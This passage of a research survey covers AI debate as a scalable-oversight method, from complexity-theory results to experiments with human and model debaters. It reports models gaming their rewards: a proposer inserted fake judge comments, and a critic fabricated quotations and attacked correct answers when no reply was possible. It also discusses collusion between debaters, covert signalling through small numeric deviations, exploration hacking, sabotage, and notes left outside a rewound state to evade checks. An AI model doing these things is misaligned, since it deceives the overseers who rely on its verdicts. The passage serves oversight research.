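questions. For 90% reliability, this is 0.8·ρ^d. The sampling protocol needs about 2.3·ρ^d debates with one question each, so the two differ by a factor of about three. The bound applies to every tree whose splits all have a sensitivity of at least ρ, not just to a few especially difficult ones.

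The doubly-efficient debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't contradict this, although its judge may ask people only one question. Bob has to predict all the other answers to know which step to challenge, so he makes about q^d queries himself.

The bound leaves some possibilities open. A claim may have another decomposition with lower sensitivity. Li and colleagues also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computation, which their proof doesn't use. A protocol might also exploit some known structure in human judgement.

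### When every part has to hold

Many arguments use the simplest rule, that a claim is true only if all of its parts are. One false part makes the claim false, so each part is a sensitive block by itself. Every part needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity ρ equals the number of parts q.

Bob can then do no better than pick a part uniformly at random, with a 1/q chance of finding a single error. Over d rounds, the work required is about q^d, the number of final parts in the whole tree, so the protocol saves essentially nothing over checking them all. By the lower bound, any checker that is 90% reliable must query at least 80% of those parts.

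The halving debate is an example with q = 2. After 20 rounds, ρ^d is 2^20, or about a million, which matches the one-in-a-million chance Bob has when he guesses. The lower bound rules out a better questioning strategy if human judgement is a black box and each step is a separate question.

When a rule needs only one true part, ρ depends on whether Alice argues that the claim is true or false. If she says that one particular part is true, Bob pursues that part, and ρ is 1. But to show that the claim is false, she has to say that every part is false. One mistake would then overturn her conclusion, and ρ is again q.

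In the factoring example, Alice's claim that none of the 1,000 intervals contains a factor has a sensitivity of 1,000. If the limit is 4, she loses as soon as she splits the claim. But if she gives the correct answer, that the number is composite, she may have to defend a proof that the primality test is reliable, and every step of that proof has to hold. So she may lose with either answer. In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes said that prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples from the original post on obfuscated arguments. Her concern had always been how to tell good arguments from obfuscated ones.

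### Are important arguments stable?

Li and colleagues think it is natural to reject fragile arguments when each part depends on uncertain human judgement. If people misjudge 1% of studies, a conclusion that rests on 50 of 99 studies is unreliable even when nobody lies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares the requirement to sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes.

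This is persuasive for questions that many separate observations bear on, but less so when the individual steps are very reliable. Barnes objected that the original definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition lets Alice use such arguments if they are short enough, because the debaters can raise the limit on ρ and run more debates. But splitting a 10,000-step proof all at once would require a limit of 10,000. Dividing the proof into smaller groups over several rounds doesn't help, since the sensitivities multiply back to 10,000. A debate is unnecessary if a computer can check the steps, but if each step needs an expert, a correct proof may be impractical to defend.

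Claims about safety often have this form too. A program is secure only if no function has a serious hole, and a plan is harmless only if no step does serious damage. Showing that most functions are secure proves very little about the whole program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that Alice provide enough tests that the code probably works even if some are weak evidence. Overlapping tests can make an argument about ordinary behaviour more stable, but they help less with a flaw that appears only on one unusual input.

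Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed independent evidence as a general way to make arguments stable. If people can judge each basic claim from many independent pieces of evidence, a majority vote corrects occasional mistakes. This technique goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable components. Brown-Cohen and Irving caution that the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If it isn't, the majority may be wrong, so here a mistaken assumption threatens safety as well as usefulness.

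Their result used the earlier definition of stability, and such voting achieves less under the corrected one. Suppose a claim needs all ten of its parts, and each part has 99 pieces of evidence in its favour. A liar can choose one part at random and falsify 50 of its 99 pieces at once. Each piece is then wrong in only about one case in 20, yet the conclusion is wrong every time. The sensitivity is 10 × 99/50, or about 20, compared with 10 for the parts alone. Independent evidence makes honest mistakes rarer, but a debater can still choose which pieces to lie about. Lowering the sensitivity requires a claim that still holds when some of its parts fail.

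Nobody knows how many true answers have arguments of this kind. Barnes gave the example of a system that learns to translate without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument that would persuade a person. She also thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her that the protocol shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into parts.

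Jacob Pfau, replying to Barnes, suggested using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" to measure how often stable arguments exist. Only the debaters would see the textbook. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to explain why the textbook's proof is more natural. Pfau noted that it is unclear what independent evidence for this would look like.

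## Proofs that treat human judgement as a black box

A programmer can turn most of a plan for reviewing contracts into code, but not the steps where a person decides whether a clause is acceptable, because nobody has an algorithm for those decisions. We can show a person a clause and record the answer, but we can't inspect the procedure that produced it. Only some theorems about provers and judges still hold when the computation contains such black boxes.

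### What it means for a theorem to relativise

An oracle answers any question in one step without showing how it found the answer. A theorem relativises if, for every oracle O, it remains true when the machine that defines the problem, the players and the judge can all query O. PSPACE then becomes PSPACE^O, the problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve when it can query O.

Since O can be anything, it can stand for human judgement, whatever that turns out to be like. Chen and colleagues quote a claim by the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that "to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't apply where a computer can do the judging, as with formal mathematical proofs. A theorem can also relativise and still assume debaters who find flaws that no real system could.

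The theorem about open debate relativises, meaning that it still holds when the debaters and the judge can query an oracle O. In the halving debate, the judge only has to check the last disputed step, and if that step is a question to O, the judge asks O. Nothing earlier in the debate depends on how O works. Debate with cross-examination also decides NEXP with access to O, as long as the questions to O have polynomial length. Bob names a step where the table records O's answer incorrectly, isolated copies of Alice supply the bits of the question, and the judge asks O.

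### Why IP = PSPACE fails with an oracle

The proof that a single prover can convince a coin-tossing judge of any true PSPACE claim turns logical formulas into polynomials. In the earlier example, the judge replaced "x and y" with x·y, set x to 7 and y to 3, and calculated 21. Suppose instead that two bits x and y pick one of four clauses, and O(x, y) is 1 if a person finds that clause acceptable. A person can judge clause (0, 1) but can't supply a value for O(7, 3), because no clause has that label.

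There is a polynomial that agrees with O on the four real clauses. Its value at (7, 3) is

12·O(0,0) − 18·O(0,1) − 14·O(1,0) + 21·O(1,1)

To calculate this, the judge needs a person's verdict on all four clauses. With 100 bits, it would need 2^100 verdicts. O has no formula, so the judge can't substitute 7 and 3 directly as it could with an ordinary formula.

A different protocol wouldn't help. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that people would accept each of 2^100 clauses, and she can convince a judge who asks at most a million questions. Now change one random clause so that people would reject it, and suppose Alice sends the same messages. The judge can notice the change only by asking about that clause, which has less than a 1 in 10^24 chance of happening. So if Alice can convince the judge when the claim is true, she can also do so when it is false. If Bob is present, he can name the bad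 clause, and the judge can check it with one question.

A program with little memory can settle the claim by trying every clause, so the problem is in PSPACE^O. This argument picks the oracle after fixing the judge, but stronger results exist. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, credit a 1994 paper by Chang and six co-authors with showing that neither IP = PSPACE nor MIP = NEXP relativises. If coin tosses determine all of O's answers, IP^O differs from PSPACE^O with probability 1. Guan and colleagues also cite impossibility results, including one by Fortnow from 1994, which show that no efficient protocol can verify every computation that uses an oracle, even if liars have limited computing power.

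Without an oracle, a coin-tossing judge can decide the same problems with one debater as with two. But for some oracles O, the judge can decide all of PSPACE^O with two debaters and only part of it with one.

### A single prover for computations that tolerate errors

In the example with 2^100 clauses, changing a single answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases and ask what one prover can do with the rest. They call a computation with ℓ questions to the oracle ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most εℓ of the answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change later questions, but correct answers to those new questions don't count as errors.

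In the example where 66 of 99 studies support a drug, the majority holds even if 16 answers are wrong, so ε can be 16/99, or about 16%. Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input, so a program that takes a majority vote qualifies only if no collection of studies it might receive is close to evenly split.

Robustness also implies low sensitivity. Any set of errors that overturns the result contains more than εℓ answers, so the sensitivity ρ is below 1/ε. Li and colleagues proved that a judge must ask many questions when sensitivity is high, but at this low sensitivity their lower bound does not rule out a protocol with about 1/ε questions.

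Chen and colleagues give such a protocol. In the simplest version, no question depends on the answer to another:

1. Alice runs the computation and lists every question with its answer.
2. She and the judge run an interactive proof that this list leads to the result she claims. The judge has to read only a few entries, but the proof may fail to reject a list that is merely close to one that gives that result.
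3. The judge puts the questions in those entries to the oracle and checks Alice's answers.
4. Alice proves that the computation really asks these questions.

The last two steps force Alice to supply entries from the true list. If her result is false, neither the true list nor any list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of its entries leads to that result. The proof in step 2 almost always rejects a list this far from supporting her result.

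When later questions depend on earlier answers, Alice could adjust one part of the list to suit another. To prevent this, the protocol makes her send a checksum of each part at the start. Only one list close to the true one can match these checksums, so she can't switch lists later.

Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of the questions, the costs are:

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Judge's computing time | Protects against |
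|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | Any prover |
| Robust, d levels of dependent questions | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial-time provers |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | n | Polynomial-time provers |

Here n is the length of the input and D is the depth of the circuit. The term εℓD can be large. For a million independent questions, a depth of 100 and an ε of 10%, the judge asks people only tens of questions, but εℓD is 10 million. A computation that tolerates 10% errors also tolerates 0.1%, so the judge can use an ε of 0.1% instead. This saves computing time by cutting εℓD to 100,000, but it takes more human time because 1/ε rises from 10 to 1,000.

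The cryptographic version avoids this trade. Alice compresses her list into a short fingerprint, proves that she knows a matching list that gives her result, and reveals the entries the judge picks at random. The protection depends on Alice being unable to find two lists with the same fingerprint, which she could do with unbounded computing power.

The last row drops the robustness condition but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. Alice commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes all the questions and another, F, that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point u and checks that F(u) = O(G(u)), which takes one question to the oracle. If any answer is wrong, the two sides are different low-degree polynomials, which agree at very few points.

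People can't act as this oracle, because G(u) is usually not a real question, just as there was no clause (7, 3). Chen and colleagues suggest using the protocol for databases, since a polynomial can extend any database to such points. Someone still has to compute the extension, and its value at a random point may depend on every entry.

Without Bob, the judge can no longer save work on claims that hold only if every part holds. If a contract passes only when people accept all 400 clauses, one wrong answer can change the verdict, so the judge would need roughly 400 questions to rule out a bad clause. Doubly-efficient debate settles the same contract with one question if people's answers are fixed.

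### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues reduce the judge's work by letting it return an AI model to an earlier state, which it can't do to a person. The judge can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state, and ask something else. The model's next answer can't depend on anything that happened between the save and the restore. They call protocols of this kind rewindable interactive proofs.

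A model restored to a saved state is in the same position as an isolated copy in cross-examination. Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs are as powerful as proofs with several isolated provers, but rewinding is more efficient. A judge who asks one of two isolated provers 1,000 questions may have only a 1/1,000 chance of catching an altered answer. With rewinding, the judge restores the saved state before each of the 1,000 questions, so Alice cannot adapt to earlier ones.

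Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice runs the computation and records the output of every gate, including the oracle's answers. She encodes this record with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over much of the encoded text. She doesn't send it.
2. The judge saves her state. It restores this state each time it wants to read another symbol of the encoded record.
3. From a few symbols, the judge checks that the record is close to that of a valid run with the claimed result, taking the oracle's answers on trust.
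4. The judge picks (ln 6)/ε of the questions at random and puts them to the oracle.

If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, so step 4 misses all of them at most 1/6 of the time. The other checks fail at most 1/6 of the time in total, so Alice has at most a 1/3 chance of passing with a wrong result. If ε is 10%, one run takes 18 questions. Thirteen runs take 234 questions and reduce her chance to less than one in a million.

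After reading the circuit once, the judge needs time roughly proportional to n + m + 1/ε, where m is the length of the output, regardless of the circuit's size. The protocol protects against unbounded provers without using cryptography. Guan and colleagues regard this as an advantage because AI systems are putting cryptographic assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They also require robustness only on the input being checked, so a majority program can be checked on a collection of studies with a clear majority even if other collections would be more evenly split.

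Cross-examination also uses isolated answers, but there Bob points to the flaw. Here the judge has to find the flaw alone, so it needs the error-correcting code and a robust computation. The advantage is that Bob doesn't have to be able to predict Alice's answers. If Alice uses random numbers, the saved state must include them, or she could give different answers each time the judge restores her.

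The guarantee fails if Alice can store anything outside the saved state. A model that can write to a file or send messages to another system could leave itself notes about earlier questions. The judge therefore has to control everything the model can write to.

Guan and colleagues measured how much work the protocol takes on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of an image with 59.4% accuracy. The computation queried the oracle on up to 67 million six-pixel views of one image and reported whether it predicted a given digit for a majority of them. The judge queried the oracle on a median of 74 to 80 views, regardless of the total. At the largest size, the judge took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with about 16 for counting all the predictions directly, but Alice took about 60 times as long as the direct count.

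The savings in questions are impressive, but the test conditions were favourable. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was correct and at least 12.5% robust, and the median robustness was about 30%. They calculated each ε from the oracle's answers to all the views. A judge that has to save human time can't do this, because it would have to ask people every question. It would need to prove in some other way that the computation is robust, or assume that it is. If the judge overestimates ε, it asks too few questions and the protection against lies may fail.

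### What a correct verdict leaves open

Chen et al. and Guan et al. treat the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* instead lets the answers vary, as doubly-efficient debate does. In this model, people may disagree but are never wrong as a group, because the probability of a "yes" counts as the truth.

The judge in that debate rejects one of Alice's probabilities only if Bob disputes it and it is clearly off, so she has a small range of acceptable numbers to choose from. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines what happens if she has an aim besides winning, such as conveying information about a question the judge isn't considering. Small deviations within the acceptable range hardly affect her chance of winning. Each one conveys little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the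 number of rounds.

The paper's remedy is to supplement the usual challenges with a check, over a sliding window of rounds, for whether Alice's numbers keep deviating from human judgement. Deviations too small to detect individually may be detectable together. The check gives the judge more work but doesn't add to the debaters' sampling in each round. It limits the strategy the paper studies but does not guarantee that the transcript conveys nothing else.

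This result is consistent with the theorem about doubly-efficient debate, which guarantees only a correct verdict. But a debater arguing in ordinary language has far more freedom than a range of acceptable numbers allows. It can choose which true points to make, how to frame them, and in what order to present them. A person who reads the debate may reach the right verdict and still form a slanted view of something else.

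### When most people make the same mistake

Asking more people helps only if their errors are independent and most of them are right. If 60% of people share the same misconception, the majority of 101 randomly chosen people will be wrong in about 98% of cases. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible causes of systematic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in oversight.

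Training can make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI systems that do research, the remaining mistakes will concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Training debaters could have a similar effect, because a debater can win by steering the debate towards questions that people get wrong in its favour.

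*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to handle such errors if people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, even if nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Before they start, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with anything he likes.

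If Alice's claim is false, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the correct answers. If her claim is true, he can also use this power to lie, so she needs an argument that holds under any set of errors of that size. Irving concludes that, with unbounded debaters, Alice can win if and only if she has such an argument. He is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computation.

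The rule could be far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to take a snapshot of Bob after he has seen the question under debate and call it Cliff. The judge asks Cliff whether a question is marked, then resets him so that his answers can't depend on earlier questions. The judge also samples questions to check that Cliff doesn't mark too many. But Cliff would have to know from the start which questions might matter anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. Irving considered building him up gradually as the debate proceeds but didn't know how to do this when different branches contain overlapping questions.

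The harder problem is deciding which questions count in "a share ε of all questions". People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters could steer towards strange questions that are almost all within that 1%. The limit could instead apply to the questions that trained debaters raise. Developers can observe those questions, but they would have to assume that people are reliable on them.

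In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that giving experts more time and resources would help in some cases. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise ε until the system could no longer do useful work, then lower it a little. As he acknowledged, this sets ε by what the system needs to remain competitive, not by what is safe.

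Another objection in the comments was that Bob might have too much power. If there are a billion equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob may mark 10 million of them. If Alice's argument depends on 1,000 questions, he can mark every one and make her lose, however well supported her claim is. Applying the limit to the questions in a single argument would avoid this, and would make the condition almost the same as the robustness that Chen and colleagues require.

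Robustness also gives some protection against systematic error. If people get at most a fraction ε of a computation's questions wrong, the result is the same as if they had answered all of them correctly. But when Alice proposes the plan for the computation, she influences which questions people answer. She can choose a plan that depends mostly on questions they get wrong, and then a large margin in the vote is not evidence that the result is true.

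### Is a second debater necessary?

Chen et al. and Guan et al. want to do without Bob because debate fails if neither model argues for the truth. Guan et al. point out that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, for example, they might share a hidden aim, and Bob might choose not to expose Alice's lies. A single-prover protocol would still protect the judge, because its guarantee covers every strategy Alice could use.

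A defender of debate can reply that the method doesn't begin with a model known to be honest. It relies on training to make Bob expose Alice's lies, and the theorems don't show whether training will succeed. The single-prover protocols don't need that training to reject lies, but they still need a prover willing and able to prove true results. If Alice fails to convince the judge in a single-prover protocol, the judge learns only that she hasn't proved her claim, whereas in a debate with an honest Bob it also learns that the claim is false.

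Bob's main advantage is that he can point to an error even if there is only one. This matters for safety claims, which often require every part to hold. For a fixed oracle, debate can settle such claims with one question, while a single prover can't save the judge much work unless the oracle has a special structure.

The advantage is smaller when people's answers vary. In the 400-clause contract example, the doubly-efficient protocol may then need more questions than checking every clause would. Bob can still name the clause he objects to, but the judge must estimate people's opinion of it very precisely to tell who is right.

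## Debates played by people and by trained models

The theorems assume that the honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument, that both debaters play almost optimally, and that the judge is right about the last small claim. Researchers have tested these assumptions by running debates, first between people and then between language models. Each assumption has failed in some of those debates. However, training experiments from 2026 suggest that an opponent can make a weak judge harder to fool.

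### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had people debate questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same amount. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both understood the physics much better than the judge. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

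At first, the debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters per turn, and crowd workers judged the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues planned to compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines, judges' accuracy without help and their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and even very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or reply with a new one, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. People judging free text have no rule like the one in the theorems, where the judge can demand an answer in a fixed format and give the win to the other side if none comes.

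The team then dropped the baselines and repeatedly ran debates, found out how the dishonest side won, and changed the rules to stop it. Most debaters and judges at this stage came from inside the project. These were iterative trials, not a controlled study, so they can show that a dishonest strategy works but not how often judges would be right in general.

The new rules made the debates more like halving. Each debater supported a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters, and then objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. These rules stopped some tricks, but a dishonest debater could still make claims that were each true but misleading together, which left the honest debater with no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about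 which answer the claims supported, and the honest debater could pursue that instead. When a random draw decided who picked the next subject, the dishonest debater could return to the same question every time it won the draw, and the debate never ended. Deducting a little of a debater's score for picking the subject fixed this.

### The iceberg and the two pipes

Dishonest debaters were harder to stop when they shifted the meaning of a term. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, because more of it is now under water, but the displacement of the ice and air together stays the same, so nothing spills. The dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and air together when the opponent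 questioned the spill, and only the ice when the opponent questioned the increase. The honest debater could explain the difference, but not reliably within the character limit. This case led to the cross-examination rule, which Barnes and colleagues found promising in several practical examples.

Cross-examination did not help with a puzzle about which of two pipes squirts water further. Beth Barnes played both sides. She was confident that without energy losses the water must travel equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe squirts further, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to give that pipe a higher pressure, which should send the water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the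 mistake.

A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler. But the judge would then have to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. One person's difficulty with one puzzle is weak evidence about how common such cases are, but Barnes and Christiano later found that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

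The rule on concessions also failed under optimal play. If a debater conceded an objection, the judge had to assume that it would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues realised that this was wrong, because debaters choose what to concede by their chance of winning the whole debate. For example, an honest debater who would defeat an objection 80% of the time should still concede it if she expects to win the debate 88% of the time after conceding. The judge then wrongly treats the objection as sound.

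Judges also made mistakes about the final claims. Barnes and Christiano blamed some of these mistakes on inattention and weak critical reasoning, so they screened the crowd workers. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, which kept the debates difficult for the judge. Screening can remove careless judges, but the honest side often needed the judge to be 99% sure of a claim about physics, and screening can't make an attentive layperson that sure.

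### Language models that debate without training for it

Early experiments with language models mostly gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. The judge had to rely on the debaters' arguments and quotations, which loosely resembles the proofs in which a judge reads only a few bits of a long input. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it helped when the debaters were models with access to information the judge lacked. Kenton and other co-authors (2024) got more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage.

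Two 2026 experiments used a judge model that was weaker than the debaters but had the same information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had one model propose a solution to a problem in code, logic or mathematics and another comment on it. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its own solution. Debate improved the judge's accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points in five of eight combinations of models and subject, and made no clear difference in the other three.

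The critic could agree with the solution, so the game was not zero-sum and none of the theorems covers it. Much of the gain may also have come from judges simply trusting the critic. For the larger Qwen models on one set of problems, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may have occurred because the problems that mislead a strong critic are probably harder. Rebuttals added almost nothing, whereas each extra round of a halving debate makes the judge's task easier.

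The research group Arcadia Alignment came closer to optimal play in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. It then worked backwards through the resulting tree. A critic that could pick from ten critiques chose the one that hurt the solution most, and a proposer that could pick from ten solutions chose the one that held up best. If the tree contained every possible statement and the players could choose from all of them, this procedure would be optimal play by definition.

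On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference, although with only 28 questions the experiment could have missed a small effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

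Arcadia turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, which weakened the critic. The critic often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one. By then the judge no longer trusted it, so the honest side could find the flaw and still lose the debate.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

These experiments used models that had not been trained to debate, but the 2018 proposal was to train debaters by rewarding the winner. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success with such training, after an earlier attempt had brought no significant gain. They gave each debater one of the two possible answers to a question to defend, so one debater always had to argue for the false one.

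Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of about the strength of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. As Alice, the model wrote a solution. As Bob, the same model wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to her, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results:

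| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| The judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| The correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The two-percentage-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse. In a field without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

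Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

The set-up resembles the second and third rows of the table of open debates, where one statement gives NP and two give Σ₂P. But in the proofs the judge only has to check one small point, while here it had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution with a mistake can still end in the right answer, so if Bob exposed a mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of the theoretical advantage of debate. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so it depended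 less on the debaters than a person overseeing a far more capable system would.

### When the critic fools the judge

Training also rewarded Bob for exploiting the judge. In early runs, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, say that accuracy collapsed without such limits. Even with the limits, Bob wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

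In the theorems' terms, training with the judge alone was unsound because Alice could win with false answers, and training with an unrestricted Bob was incomplete because she could no longer defend true ones. A word limit makes the debate somewhat more balanced, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. The judge in the PSPACE proof needs no such limit because it ignores everything except the step it has to check.

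An extra turn for Alice to rebut Bob can also help. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations and attributed them to Alice. When Alice could answer him, accuracy came close to the normal judge's accuracy without a rebuttal. A rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

Wells and colleagues found less reassuring behaviour in work from July 2026 that Kenton and colleagues discuss. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems, with a smaller Llama model as one of the judges. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct ones, and the judge increasingly rejected them. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Again, the gap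 between debaters and judge was in reasoning ability, and the judge did not follow the checking procedure of any theorem. Each protocol was run only once, so the results show that this behaviour can occur, but not how often.

The solutions improved even as the judge got worse because the proposer learns from differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most correct solutions lose, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob for a similar reason. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's attacks only need to improve that answer. This is a reasonable way to train a model to solve problems, but it offers little to someone who wants to rely on the judge's verdict.

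Kenton and colleagues also separated finding a mistake from convincing the judge of it. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for saying whether a solution was right, he learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. The main obstacle in these debates was therefore that the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent, not that Bob couldn't recognise a wrong answer. A theorem that assumes a reliable judge doesn't address this problem.

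It is still unclear whether Bob, the critic, needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic did no better than no critic, but Arcadia found that an untrained critic was enough. The results may differ because Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which gives Alice many thousands of chances to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, while Arcadia only chose the best of ten solutions. Arcadia suspects that its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a stronger critic to matter.

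### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The theorems describe the equilibrium of the debate game, but training changes both debaters' strategies at once and may never reach it. For example, Alice may rely on a misleading shortcut until Bob learns to attack it. She then switches to a second one, and when Bob concentrates on that and forgets how to attack the first, she returns to the first. Each could win half the time throughout, so a steady win rate doesn't show that they have reached equilibrium.

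A player's regret in a zero-sum game is the difference between what it earned and what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero, a standard result guarantees that the average of their strategies over time approaches an equilibrium. Learning algorithms can achieve this even in very large games if they have a procedure for finding good responses to the opponent's current strategy. In debate, however, finding a good response can require finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so such a procedure may not exist. The guarantee also applies to the average of the strategies, while developers normally deploy the last one.

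Kenton and colleagues checked for cycles by matching each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles. This is good evidence that training stabilised, but weaker evidence that it reached an equilibrium, because a debater can also stop improving because it failed to find a better strategy. Bob's hidden ability to recognise wrong answers suggests that better critiques were possible, at least with a more receptive judge.

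Guan and Hou used prover-estimator debate, a protocol from one of the theorems for bounded debaters, to study how its incentives can fail in practice. The mathematics experiments used none of the protocols from those theorems.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that it might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. Their argument has four steps:

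1. Training has brought the system close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems are relevant mainly to the second step. For that step, the sketch still has to assume good human input, meaning that people's judgements (or a model's predictions of them) usually reward the right answer on the questions that actually come up. This last condition matters because, as the experiments show, a judge may be reliable on ordinary critiques but unreliable on those a trained Bob writes. The sketch also assumes stable arguments. Without them, the system would give no answer instead of a false one, which would make it less useful but not directly unsafe.

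For the first step, the debaters must not hold back. A model might engage in exploration hacking, which means avoiding an argument that would win so that training never reinforces it. One proposed test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the debaters had not left good strategies untried. The sketch lists several such ideas, but Buhl and her co-authors say that nobody currently knows how to get a robust guarantee.

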